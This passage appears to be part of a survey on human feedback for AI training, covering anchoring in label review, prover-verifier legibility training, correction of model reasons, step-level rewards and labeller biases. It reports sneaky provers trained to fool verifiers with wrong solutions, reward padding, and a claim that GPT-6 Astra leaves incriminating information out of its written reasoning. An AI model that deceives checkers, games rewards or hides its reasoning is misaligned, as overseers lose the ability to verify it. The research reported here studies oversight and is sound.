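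Training on the corrected labels brought almost no benefit. When the researchers corrected the whole tweet dataset, including the test labels, a small emotion model's F1 rose from 0.689 to 0.692. When they corrected only the training labels and tested on the original ones, F1 fell to 0.680. The second dataset showed the same pattern. The tiny gain therefore depended on testing against labels that a language model had changed. The fall is also hard to interpret, because the original test labels contain errors. Using GPT-style predictions directly as labels, without the filter, was clearly worse and lowered F1 to 0.613.

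### Labelling before seeing the model's answer

Labellers can get the model's reminders without the anchoring if they judge each item before seeing the model's output. Duolingo works this way, and an item gets a second look if the labeller's answer differs from the model's. The model's output may still sway the labeller at that stage, but the team has the original label and can check how often people switch from a right label to a wrong one.

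Label-first designs lose the main advantage of reviewing, because people still have to label everything. Duolingo cut a job of about two weeks to about three hours, but it did so by having a model apply the refined guidelines in place of routine human labelling. Gao and colleagues didn't compare their design with ordinary reviewing, so the evidence for it comes mainly from experiments like Schroeder's. A less laborious compromise would be to have people label a random sample without suggestions and score the model only on that sample. This would avoid mistaking a score of 0.47 for one of 0.79, but it would not improve the other labels.

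Giving the review to an AI judge doesn't avoid anchoring. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of another model's errors when it judged the items from scratch, but only 11% when the prompt included the earlier wrong label.

### When another check adds nothing

Hiding the model's answer doesn't help if people and models make the same mistake independently, for example because they all favour longer answers. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, work out what a further check is worth in that situation. They assume that the chance of a reviewer supporting a label is

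σ(w + d) if the label is right, and σ(−w + d) if it is wrong,

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, w is how well reviewers can tell right from wrong, and d is the push from a shared bias towards that label (zero if there is no such bias).

Suppose w = 1. Unbiased reviewers support a right label 73% of the time and a wrong one 27% of the time, so a few checks are enough to tell them apart. But if a bias with d = 2 favours a wrong label, reviewers support it 73% of the time, as often as unbiased reviewers support a right one.

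Suppose a developer is initially 70% sure that a label is right and thinks there is a 30% chance of such a bias. Ten reviewers check the label, and seven support it. If the developer treated the checks as independent evidence and ignored the bias, they would become 99% sure. If they allowed for the bias, they would be only 84% sure. Further checks of the same kind would leave them about 84% sure, because those checks can't distinguish a right label from a wrong one when the bias is present.

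Real AI judgements can be just as uninformative. On a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, Yang and colleagues found that later judgements supported the first choice almost equally often when it was wrong (68.5%) and when it was right (68.8%), so paying for more of them would waste money.

A new label can help where another check can't, if the bias affects it differently. JABER is a procedure that estimates the chance of a shared bias and the chance that the label is right, then weighs the cost of another check, a new label or a final decision by an arbitrator. One test used the false claim that *The Hobbit* was not published on 21 September 1937. The researchers gave the reviewing model and the relabelling model the same background note, which wrongly gave the date as 22 September. Both models relied on the note and judged the claim true, so the new label didn't correct the error.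 JABER then estimated a 76% chance that this judgment was right and called in an arbitrator, which looked up the evidence itself and corrected the label.

The measured benefits are modest so far. In simulations, JABER reduced the combined cost of checks and errors by an average of 4.65% compared with a version that didn't track how correctness and bias were linked. On 40 factual claims, JABER made no errors, but a version that fixed the order of checks in advance also made none, at the same cost. All the judges in that test were AI models, so nobody yet knows how well the method handles biases that people share with AI models.

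JABER also requires an estimate of how strongly a bias affects each kind of check, which the researchers got from 16 claims with known answers. In most labelling projects, people would have to supply those answers. If those people share the bias, the estimate will miss it. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) acknowledges that human correction of a model's labels has the same limit in general.

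## Must a model give up accuracy to be easier to check?

The most useful aids that researchers have given labellers so far were those that people could check, such as quoted evidence. Developers could train models to produce more checkable outputs, but this might make the models less accurate. An older version of this worry was about understanding the model itself. An interpretable model, such as a short list of rules or a points system, works in a way that a person can follow. An opaque model, such as a deep neural network, combines its inputs in ways too complicated to follow. Many researchers assumed that opaque models were more accurate, and that anyone who wanted a model they could understand therefore had to accept more mistakes.

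Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls the trade-off between accuracy and explainability a myth. She criticises a chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as explainability rises. The chart was not based on data, and its axes had no units. Her claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns such as age or number of arrests. She argues that simple methods often do about as well as complicated ones on such data once it has been properly prepared.

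Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. An algorithm called CORELS produced a three-rule model that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, the two models made each kind of mistake about equally often. The shorter model is also easier to apply correctly because it needs fewer entries. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

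However, COMPAS is a weak benchmark. Rudin notes that experts designed it by hand, and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that three public rules can match the accuracy of a long secret formula, but not that they can match the best opaque model.

CORELS chooses the rules that minimise

share of training examples misclassified + λ × number of rules.

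With λ = 0.01, the method adds another rule only if that rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. So it does trade accuracy for simplicity, at least on the training data. Rudin claims that the loss of accuracy is often close to zero on real problems, and that interpretability can even make up for it. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again.

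### Later comparisons on tables

Later studies partly support Rudin. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven generalised additive models with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets. Generalised additive models score each feature separately and add up the scores, so a reader can plot how each feature affects the prediction. The researchers found "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability.

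Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, got a less favourable result on 51 datasets hand-picked from 1,053. They included a leading additive model, the Explainable Boosting Machine, but the strongest models they name are all opaque: large collections of decision trees, deep neural networks and, on small datasets, pretrained models. They ranked the models by Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. A 400-point lead predicts a win rate of 91%. But Elo ignores the size of each win, so a model that was only slightly better on every dataset would have a much higher rating. An opaque model can therefore usually win even if there is no strict trade-off, and the ratings don't show whether its lead is large enough to matter.

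A model described as interpretable can still be hard to check. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that additive models which combine pairs of features often learn shapes so irregular that a practitioner can't compare them with what is known about the subject. His alternative uses 15 components, each a single smooth peak or valley over two features. On a bike-rental dataset, its typical error was 66 rentals, compared with 100 for an Explainable Boosting Machine that scored each feature separately and 49 for one that could also learn pairs freely. On this dataset, the simpler shapes reduced accuracy somewhat, but including the right pairs of features made a bigger difference.

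These studies measure accuracy carefully but barely measure how easy a model is to check. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. They used stand-ins for interpretability, such as the size of a decision tree, because human judgements of it are subjective. The "interpretability tax" they report is longer training time. Testing whether a model is easier to check requires asking people to find its mistakes.

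### Two conditions for a checkable solution

A language model contains billions of numbers, so nobody can read it as they would read three rules. But people can read the solutions it writes. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether training could make those solutions easier to check, using models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems.

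They first trained a model only to get the final answer right. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways. Later the solutions became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still mostly right. The reward depended only on the answer, so training did not favour readable working.

To train for legibility as well, Kirchner and colleagues used two models. A prover writes solutions, and a smaller verifier estimates whether each solution is correct. The prover's solutions are perfectly checkable if they meet two conditions:

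- Completeness: for every problem, the prover writes a correct solution and the verifier accepts it.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

For the coat whose price falls by 20% and then rises by 20%, completeness means that the prover writes something like "100 × 0.8 × 1.2 = 96" and the verifier accepts it. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every argument for $100, however plausible. Either condition is easy to meet alone, since a verifier can meet completeness by accepting everything or soundness by rejecting everything. Real models can meet both conditions only approximately.

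### A round of training

Kirchner and colleagues divided the problems into two halves, one for training the verifier and one for training the prover. Each round starts by training the verifier on right and wrong solutions to the same problem, using the Bradley-Terry formula to teach it to score the right ones higher. A program replaces human labellers here by checking each solution's final number against the known answer.

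The prover then trains with reinforcement learning. It is a single model whose prompt assigns it either a helpful or a sneaky role. In both roles, it gets the highest rewards for solutions that the verifier scores highly, provided they are correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky role. The next round's verifier trains on a mixture that includes these new solutions, so it learns to reject errors that the previous verifier missed. Both models restart from their original state each round, and only the verifier's training data changes.

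The table works through the reward for four invented solutions to one problem. The score is relative to the average of the four.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Right | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, a correct but unconvincing solution loses a full point, while a wrong but mildly convincing one loses only half a point. The reward deliberately puts being convincing first, which may partly explain why the final model lost accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but the verifier didn't steadily become harder to fool. They suspect the two roles quickly settled into different styles. A verifier could then separate right from wrong solutions by style, without learning to find errors.

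In theory, this game leads to the two conditions. If the verifier would accept some wrong solution, the sneaky prover could get a higher reward by writing it, and the verifier's error rate would rise. When the verifier commits to a strategy and the prover responds as well as possible, the result is stable only if no such solution exists and every solution the helpful prover writes is correct and accepted. Kirchner and colleagues prove this for a prover that can write any solution, but there is no such guarantee when training real networks.

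In practice, verifiers became harder to fool. The researchers trained separate provers for up to 8,000 steps to attack them. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's training compute withstood every attack after the initial round, but one with a thousandth remained vulnerable for several more rounds.

### Could people check the solutions too?

A small model's approval would be of little use if people still couldn't follow the working. In the main human test, 75 labellers made nearly 16,000 judgements of solutions from the starting model, two stages of the correctness-only training and each round of legibility training. They had 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. The researchers balanced right and wrong solutions, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

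Labellers were slower and less accurate when checking solutions from a model trained only for correctness than when checking the starting model's. The decline was greatest on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking is most useful. When the model was also trained for legibility, labellers became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as the starting model's, and it solved far more problems than the starting model but fewer than the correctness-only model. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put its accuracy at 60% and the correctness-only model's at 80%. The accuracy lost by training a model to be legible as well as correct, here 20 points, is called the legibility tax.

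Whether the loss of accuracy is worthwhile depends on how much better people become at judging the answers. Suppose the correctness-only model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, but its working is so hard to follow that labellers correctly judge only 60% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. They accept 480 right answers and 80 wrong ones. Now suppose the legible model gets 600 right and labellers correctly judge 80% of each kind. They accept the same numbers of right and wrong answers as before, so someone who uses only accepted answers does equally well with either model. If legibility improved labellers' accuracy by less than this, the model that is harder to read would be the better choice for that person.

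### Why the verifier's size matters

Legibility training behaved similarly when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's training compute. With only one ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover wrote nonsense. One problem asked for the age of a girl's father, which was 45. The prover wrote at length about "useful concepts" and "useful notations", added up some dollars and answered 385. A verifier this weak may be unable to tell a right solution from a wrong one even when the working is clear, so the prover learns to write whatever happens to score well.

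Training failed differently when the verifier was as large as the prover. The prover became accurate but hard to read, and the verifier didn't become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. A large verifier can probably also follow convoluted working, which would put little pressure on the prover to write simply. The researchers acknowledge that poorly chosen training settings could explain both failures. Even if the verifier sizes caused them, nobody knows which size best stands in for a human labeller, or whether that size would change on harder problems.

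### How far the result reaches

Some of the human evidence comes from a smaller pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. Ten labellers, given a minute per solution, saw solutions from each training round in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have changed their accuracy. The main test doesn't share this problem. But the pilot is the only human evidence that sneaky solutions became harder to spot during training, a claim in the paper's abstract that omits the caveat. It is also the only human evidence on solutions trained against a verifier as large as the prover.

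The main test also measured only what labellers could check in 45 seconds. With more time and a calculator, they might have checked the correctness-only model's solutions better. The researchers left out problems whose sampled solutions were all right or all wrong, about a third in each round. The results therefore don't cover problems that the model solved consistently, which would make up much of the work in ordinary use.

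The training also requires known answers, so it works best where labellers are least needed. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to write legibly on school mathematics would also write legibly about questions without known answers, but they trained on only one dataset and didn't test this. Some judgements may be impossible to put into words. For example, most people recognise a friend's face but can't write a proof of who it is.

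The size of the loss in accuracy is also uncertain. Stopping the correctness-only training earlier would have produced a less accurate but more legible model, which would have narrowed the gap. The prover also had to solve each problem and write for its reader in the same text. A person who had to write a clean proof without rough notes would probably make more mistakes too.

### A separate model to write up the solution

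Kirchner and colleagues therefore suggested letting one model work in whatever way is most accurate and training another to turn its working into a legible solution. Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver only for correctness and then froze it. A translator reads the problem and the solver's working, and writes a version for the verifier. In one role, the translator must keep the solver's answer, while in the other it is given the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. The solver and translator both started from Llama 2, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023, and the verifier was smaller.

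| Model | Correct answers on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator together | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be both correct and legible | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. But this was almost guaranteed, because the translator's prompt included the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The 22.3% also overstates how much accuracy is lost by training one model to do both jobs. That model had to write its proof without working through the problem first, which Kim and Lee acknowledge may be another main cause of its low score.

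The accuracy figures don't show whether the translations were easier for people to check. Kim and Lee ran no human test, and one of their examples is discouraging. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. Before training, the translator's solution was wordy but included every step, ending with 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, it was much shorter, giving 42 for the first day and 126 for the second, then "Answer: 168", without the addition. The sneaky translation had the same two steps and ended with "Answer: 126 books". A reader can tell which is right only by doing the missing step. This is one example, but it shows that scoring by a small verifier can favour shorter solutions that leave out a step people need.

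The solver also gets 43% of the problems wrong, and the translator must then write up the wrong answer as clearly as it can. Kim and Lee adjusted the reward to discourage very convincing arguments for wrong answers. However, an argument that is less convincing than average loses 2 points, while a more convincing one loses at most about 1.7, because the scores are standardised across four attempts. So even when the answer is wrong, the translator gets a higher reward for being slightly more convincing than average. A later section discusses the larger question of whether training makes models more convincing than they are correct.

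### Does the write-up have to show how the model got there?

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. They also prompt the translator to use the solver's reasoning, but the reward doesn't depend on whether it does. The translator could use a completely different method and still count as faithful.

This is harmless when a labeller is judging a single answer. Suppose the solver had seen the coat problem before and recalled $96, and the translator wrote "100 × 0.8 × 1.2 = 96". The labeller could check the calculation and correctly accept the answer, just as they could check the route through the maze in Fok and Weld's argument.

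The difference matters when people want to know about the solver as well as its answer. A solver that recalled $96 may fail when the shop changes its prices by 30%, and the neat calculation would hide this weakness. Reading the solver's original reasoning might reveal it, but according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the new GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information there. A labeller who corrects a faulty line in the translation may be correcting a step that the solver never took. Training on that correction could improve the translation while the solver keeps making the same mistake.

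## Can people usefully correct a model's reasons as well as its answers?

Correcting a model's stated reasoning helps only if the correction changes how the model reaches its answers. This is easier to test on image or text classifiers, because researchers can measure which parts of an input affect a prediction. Correct labels aren't always enough, because a classifier can give the right answer for a wrong reason, such as a watermark that happens to appear on most photos of one kind. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, point out that standard tests don't easily expose such a model. It scores well until it is tested on photos without the watermark.

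*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a model that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were at lower risk, when they are actually at higher risk. These patients had done well because hospitals gave them better care. The recorded outcomes were accurate, so rechecking them would not have revealed the problem.

To study this under controlled conditions, Ross and colleagues added a false cue to MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, by putting a small grey patch in a random corner of each image. In the training images the shade depended on the digit, so every 7 had a patch of shade 80 and every 3 a patch of shade 180, on a scale from 0 to 255. In the test images the shades were random. A small neural network trained without patches got 98% of its training images and 96% of its test images right. Trained with patches, the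 same network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. More labelled images from the same source wouldn't have helped, because their patches would have matched their labels too.

### Penalising a wrong reason

Ross and colleagues' remedy is to mark the features that shouldn't matter and penalise the model for being sensitive to them. Training minimises

label error + λ₁ × Σ (A_nd × g_nd)² + λ₂ × Σ θ²,

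where the first sum runs over every image n and every pixel d. A_nd is 1 if someone has marked that pixel as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The sensitivity g_nd is the derivative, with respect to that pixel, of the sum of the logarithms of the model's class probabilities. In other words, it measures how much the model's probabilities would shift if the pixel became slightly lighter or darker. The last term is a standard penalty that keeps the model's weights θ small.

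Suppose a simple two-class model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and applies the logistic function. If the patch has a weight of 2 and the model gives its answer a probability of 90%, the magnitude of its sensitivity to the patch is 1.6 and the penalty is 1.6² = 2.56, before multiplying by λ₁. At the same probability, a weight of 1 would reduce the penalty to 0.64. The model still has to get the labels right, so it has to rely more on the strokes of the digit.

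Developers usually pick the λ₁ that scores best on held-out data, but held-out images with the same matching patches would favour a model that uses them. Ross and colleagues instead chose λ₁ so that the label error and the penalty were of similar size. If λ₁ is much too high, the model fails to learn from the labels and does no better than guessing.

With the patches marked, accuracy on the test images returned to the level of the network trained without patches. But the researchers had added the patches themselves, so they knew exactly where each one was. They acknowledge that marking features is harder when individual features mean little to a person, as with most pixels.

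They also tried a method that needs no marking. It trains a series of models, penalising each for relying on the features that earlier ones used most, and an expert then picks the model with the most sensible reasons. On the digits, the second model in the series already recovered normal accuracy. Choosing among a few models is much less work than marking thousands of images, though the expert still has to recognise a bad reason.

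### Turning a correction into new examples

The penalty requires access to a model's derivatives. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed a method that works with any classifier, which they call explanatory interactive learning. Each round has five steps:

1. The model picks an unlabelled item, typically one it is unsure about.
2. It predicts a label, and LIME, the method behind some of the highlights in the film-review experiment, shows which features influenced the prediction.
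3. The labeller corrects the label if it is wrong. If the label is right but the reason is wrong, the labeller marks the features that shouldn't have counted.
4. A program makes copies of the item with the same label but changes the marked features, for example to random values.
5. The model trains again with the item and its copies included.

If a labeller marks the patch on a 7, the program adds 7s with patches of other shades. The shade then becomes a less reliable guide to the digit.

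Teso and Kersting tested the copying step on 70,000 images of clothing with the same kind of planted patch. Without corrections, a neural network got 48% of the test images right. One altered copy of each training image raised this to 82%. Ross and colleagues' penalty reached 85%, and several copies per image did slightly better. One copy may not be enough because the patch still matches the label in about half of the training images.

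These corrections were simulated too, by a program that corrected every training image without making a mistake, so the results show how much perfect corrections could help. The only people in the study were 17 students, who knew the correct rule and watched a model learn to classify images of nine squares. The model's predictions were the same in each session. When the students saw no explanations, 35% thought the model had learned the rule, but only 12% did when the explanations kept highlighting the wrong squares. So people can notice a wrong reason in a very simple case, but the students didn't have to correct it.

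### When do reasons repay the time?

*Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) measured how much longer labelling takes when people also give reasons. Four labellers marked film reviews as positive or negative and highlighted the phrases that justified each label. Three took roughly twice as long as they did for labels alone, and the fourth took about 4.5 times as long. The researchers then made copies of each review with a highlighted phrase deleted, and trained a classifier to be less confident about the copies than about the original.

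| Reviews labelled | No reasons | Reasons on half | Reasons on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 86.9% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| 1,600 | 88.5% | 91.7% | 92.2% |

If giving reasons doubles the labelling time, 800 reviews with reasons take as long to label as 1,600 without, and give slightly higher accuracy (89.3% compared with 88.5%). Giving reasons for only half of the 800 saves a quarter of that time and loses almost no accuracy. But for the labeller who took 4.5 times as long to give reasons, doing so for half the reviews would take as long as labelling 2,200 without them, and the extra labels might have been more useful.

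The test set had only 200 reviews, so a difference of 0.8 points is fewer than two reviews. One of the researchers provided all the reasons used in training and highlighted more than eight phrases per review. A hired labeller might be less thorough, but the second half of the reasons added only a small benefit, which suggests that this may not matter much.

*ER-Test* (2022) repeated the comparison with a pretrained language model. Online labellers took 141 seconds to label a short text. Highlighting their reasons as well again nearly doubled the time, to 263 seconds. The model learned from short film reviews, and training penalised it when the words that influenced it differed from the highlighted ones. The table gives the results for one of the better versions of this penalty. The last column shows the results when a ready-made list of positive and negative words replaced the highlights.

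| Test data | No reasons | Highlighted reasons | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews, as in training | 94.2% | 94.1% | 94.5% |
| Amazon product reviews | 90.7% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Yelp restaurant reviews | 92.1% | 94.6% | 94.1% |
| Long film reviews | 89.8% | 95.5% | 95.8% |

Reasons made no difference on the kind of text the model had trained on, but they helped on other kinds. This fits the patch experiments, where a wrong reason did harm only when the test images differed from the training images. But the word list did about as well as the reasons and took no labelling time, so asking for a reason on every item is wasteful when people can state it once for the whole task.

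The results also vary a lot. With highlights on a random 15% of the training texts, accuracy on long film reviews was 86.2%, lower than with no highlights. This makes claims of large savings in labelling time hard to trust. *ER-Test* reports that spending 30 minutes adding reasons to labelled texts, enough for about 16 texts, helped as much as 24 hours of new labels. But in its test on altered film reviews, both had almost no effect: accuracy was 83.4% with no extra work, 83.6% after the 30 minutes of reasons and 83.5% after the 24 hours of labels.

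Correcting a model's reasons is therefore most likely to be worth the time when labelled examples are scarce, or when developers suspect that the training data contains a cue that won't predict the right answer later. In a test with small coloured images, Ross and colleagues needed fewer than 100 examples to reach 95% accuracy when they marked everything outside the relevant squares as irrelevant, compared with almost 10,000 without the marks.

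### Right labels, poor reasons

These benefits depend on people giving good reasons, which even someone who labels correctly may not be able to do. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022) notes that explaining a label takes deeper knowledge than choosing it. People also leave out whatever seems obvious. In one dataset described in the survey, a labeller explained why "blond child" contradicts "the child has brown hair" by writing that the child "would not have brown hair if he/she was blond", which adds almost nothing to the label. *REV* (2022) found that many crowdsourced reasons in a dataset of common-sense questions were noisy or uninformative.

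The same words can even support opposite labels. In Zaidan and colleagues' study, one person labelled some reviews positive and another wrongly labelled them negative, yet four of the phrases they highlighted as evidence overlapped. One of these phrases described a film as "an incredibly difficult chamber drama paired with a ghost story".

A quicker method is to give people the correct label and ask only for the reason, which took 110 seconds per text in *ER-Test*. However, *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) warns that people often make mistakes when they explain someone else's choice. Its labellers therefore gave reasons only for labels they had chosen themselves.

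A bad reason can do more damage than a bad label, because it can affect every item with the same feature. Ross and colleagues used coloured images that followed two valid rules, one about the corners and one about the top row. When the researchers told the model to ignore the corners, its accuracy fell until it had enough examples to learn the other rule. Labellers may also miss the reasons that most need correcting. In Ghai and colleagues' income experiment, explanations made the weaker labellers more likely to accept wrong predictions.

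Developers can limit the damage by trusting corrections only partly. Ross and colleagues penalise marked features instead of deleting them, because the marks may be wrong. Teso and Kersting suggest giving altered copies less weight when labellers are unreliable.

### Labelling the steps of a solution

A language model's written working is the closest equivalent to a highlighted reason. Suppose a model solves the coat problem like this: the price falls by $20 to $80, 20% of $80 is $18, and $80 + $18 = $96. The answer is right only because two mistakes cancel out. Labelling only the final answer would reward both mistakes, while labelling each step would catch them.

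*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the two kinds of reward:

answer-level reward = 1 if the final answer is correct, 0 otherwise

step-level reward = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where r_t is the score for step t.

Step labels also help when the answer is wrong. Suppose a solution has ten steps, each with an independent 5% chance of a mistake, and any mistake makes the answer wrong. About 40% of solutions will be wrong, and these will contain 1.25 mistakes on average. If every step gets the same label as the answer, nearly nine in ten of the steps marked wrong will be correct. The model can still learn from such labels, but training takes many more solutions to identify which steps cause the failures.

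In 2023, Lightman and colleagues compared step labels with final-answer labels for training reward models on mathematics. Step labels did significantly better, according to *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026). *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) credits this work and a study by Uesato and colleagues (2022) with showing that step labels often reveal errors that aren't visible in the final answer.

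The drawback is the amount of labelling. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of a 12-step legal compliance check, where an expert or a trained model must judge every step instead of one verdict. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) describes a compromise where labellers judge only every k-th step. Labellers can also stop at the first mistake, as the mathematics labeller at Outlier did. Some developers partly automate step labelling. But *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that step labels remain costly, and that in some subjects it isn't clear what makes an intermediate step correct.

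Step rewards can also encourage padding. If each correct step earns a point, a model can double its reward by splitting three steps into six. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that step-level feedback can make reasoning needlessly long unless developers add an overall constraint. It also says that most reinforcement learning for reasoning uses only answer-level rewards, which are easy to produce when a program can check the answer.

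Answer-level rewards may teach a model more about the steps than they seem to. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that learns to judge whether solutions succeed and is rewarded only for correct verdicts. Its theorem depends on how uncertain the outcome remains once each step is known to be right or wrong. If a solution succeeds exactly when all its steps are right, the steps fully determine the outcome, and a model that judges outcomes accurately must have picked up information about them. But if half of all flawed solutions still reach the right answer, knowing that a solution is flawed isn't enough to tell whether it succeeds. The model could then judge outcomes as well as possible without learning much about the steps.

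So human labels on reasoning steps probably add little in 2026 where a program can check the answer and a mistake in the reasoning nearly always makes that answer wrong. They should be more valuable where wrong reasoning often leads to right answers, as with the planted patches, or where no program can check the answer. Lightman and colleagues tested only mathematics, so their result doesn't show how well labellers would judge steps in those other subjects.

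### Written feedback and edits

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* describes step labels and comparisons as compressed forms of written feedback. For example, the comment "You took 20% of the original price, but the rise applies to $80" becomes "step 2: wrong", and the explanation is lost. Hartmann and Sonntag describe one way to keep the explanation, in which a program translates the comment into a rule and uses it to label new examples. If a labeller writes that a post is an advert because it offers a discount code, the program can label every other post with a discount code as an advert.

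One sentence can therefore produce many labels, but any mistake in it is repeated across them. If 1,000 posts contain a discount code and 900 of them are adverts, the rule labels all 1,000 as adverts and gets 100 wrong. Those errors all go in the same direction, so the labeller's vague reason creates a systematic bias in the data.

Edits can be used directly as training data, because a method called direct preference optimisation can train a model on pairs of original and edited answers without a separate reward model. If an editor changes only "$20" to "$16" and "$100" to "$96", the two versions have the same length and style, so the model can learn only from the correction. Careless edits lose this advantage. The bad edits in *HelpSteer3*, for example, mostly deleted text, so training on them would teach a model that shorter answers are better.

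People also edit a model's drafts for their own purposes, which gives developers feedback without any labelling time. In 2024, Ge Gao and colleagues proposed learning users' preferences from such edits. But an edit shows what someone changed, not why. A user who deletes "I hope this finds you well" from an email may want shorter emails, dislike that phrase or know the recipient well. Further edits would help distinguish these explanations, but asking the user might be quicker.

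## Which systematic errors appear in human feedback?

A comparison gives developers even less information than an edit, because it shows only which answer a labeller chose. Researchers can still look for patterns across thousands of comparisons, or change one feature of an answer and see whether labellers' judgements change. Both methods suggest that labellers tend to favour answers that are long, neatly formatted, confident or agreeable.

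### Length and formatting

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) measured the length and formatting of chosen and rejected answers. People made some of the choices, in about 50,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. GPT-4 made the rest for AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions.

| Feature | Chosen by people | Rejected by people | Chosen by GPT-4 | Rejected by GPT-4 |
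|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 192 | 160 | 325 | 239 |
| Contains bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| Contains a list | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Contains an exclamation mark | 18.5% | 15.8% | 23.3% | 21.8% |

The answers that people chose were 20% longer than those they rejected. This doesn't prove that length swayed them, because a longer answer may contain more of what the user needed. The effect of formatting is also hard to separate from quality, because better models may use more lists. To isolate formatting, the researchers made 200 pairs of answers for each feature, and the answers in each pair differed only in that feature. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the one with a list 76% of the time, whereas a judge that ignored formatting would do so about 50% of the time. People didn't judge these pairs, so the study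 doesn't show how much formatting alone influences human labellers.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how little biased data it takes to change a reward model. They removed every answer with bold text or lists from a set of comparisons, then added pairs of answers that differed only in that one had a list, which was always marked as better. Without these pairs, the reward model preferred lists 51% of the time. This rose to 71.5% when the pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% at 0.7%. For bold text, making 0.7% of the data biased pairs raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%.

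The added pairs could teach the reward model only to score lists higher, and no other comparisons counteracted this. Real labellers' choices also depend on content, and some favour responses without lists, so 0.7% of ordinary human data would probably have a much smaller effect. Still, the experiment shows that a few consistent labels can determine how a reward model scores a feature that the rest of the data barely covers.

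### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of labellers mark errors in 900 texts and another group rate the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. False claims lowered it much less, so a single overall score can hide them.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively. Labellers marked the errors in these answers, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

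| Wording | Answers in which labellers reported a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Labellers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' percentages are consistent with 6 errors in 48 cautious answers, 12 in 59 normal ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones, so the difference between assertive and normal answers may be due to chance. But nothing suggests that assertive answers contained fewer errors than normal ones, and labellers reported only half as many in them.

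Whatever the wording, labellers reported errors in fewer answers than the researchers did, even though they had been told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60p per pair, and median pay was over £13 an hour, which suggests they spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. Hosking and colleagues combined several people's marks in their first experiment by taking the most common one. If they did so here too, an error that only one person noticed would not have been counted.

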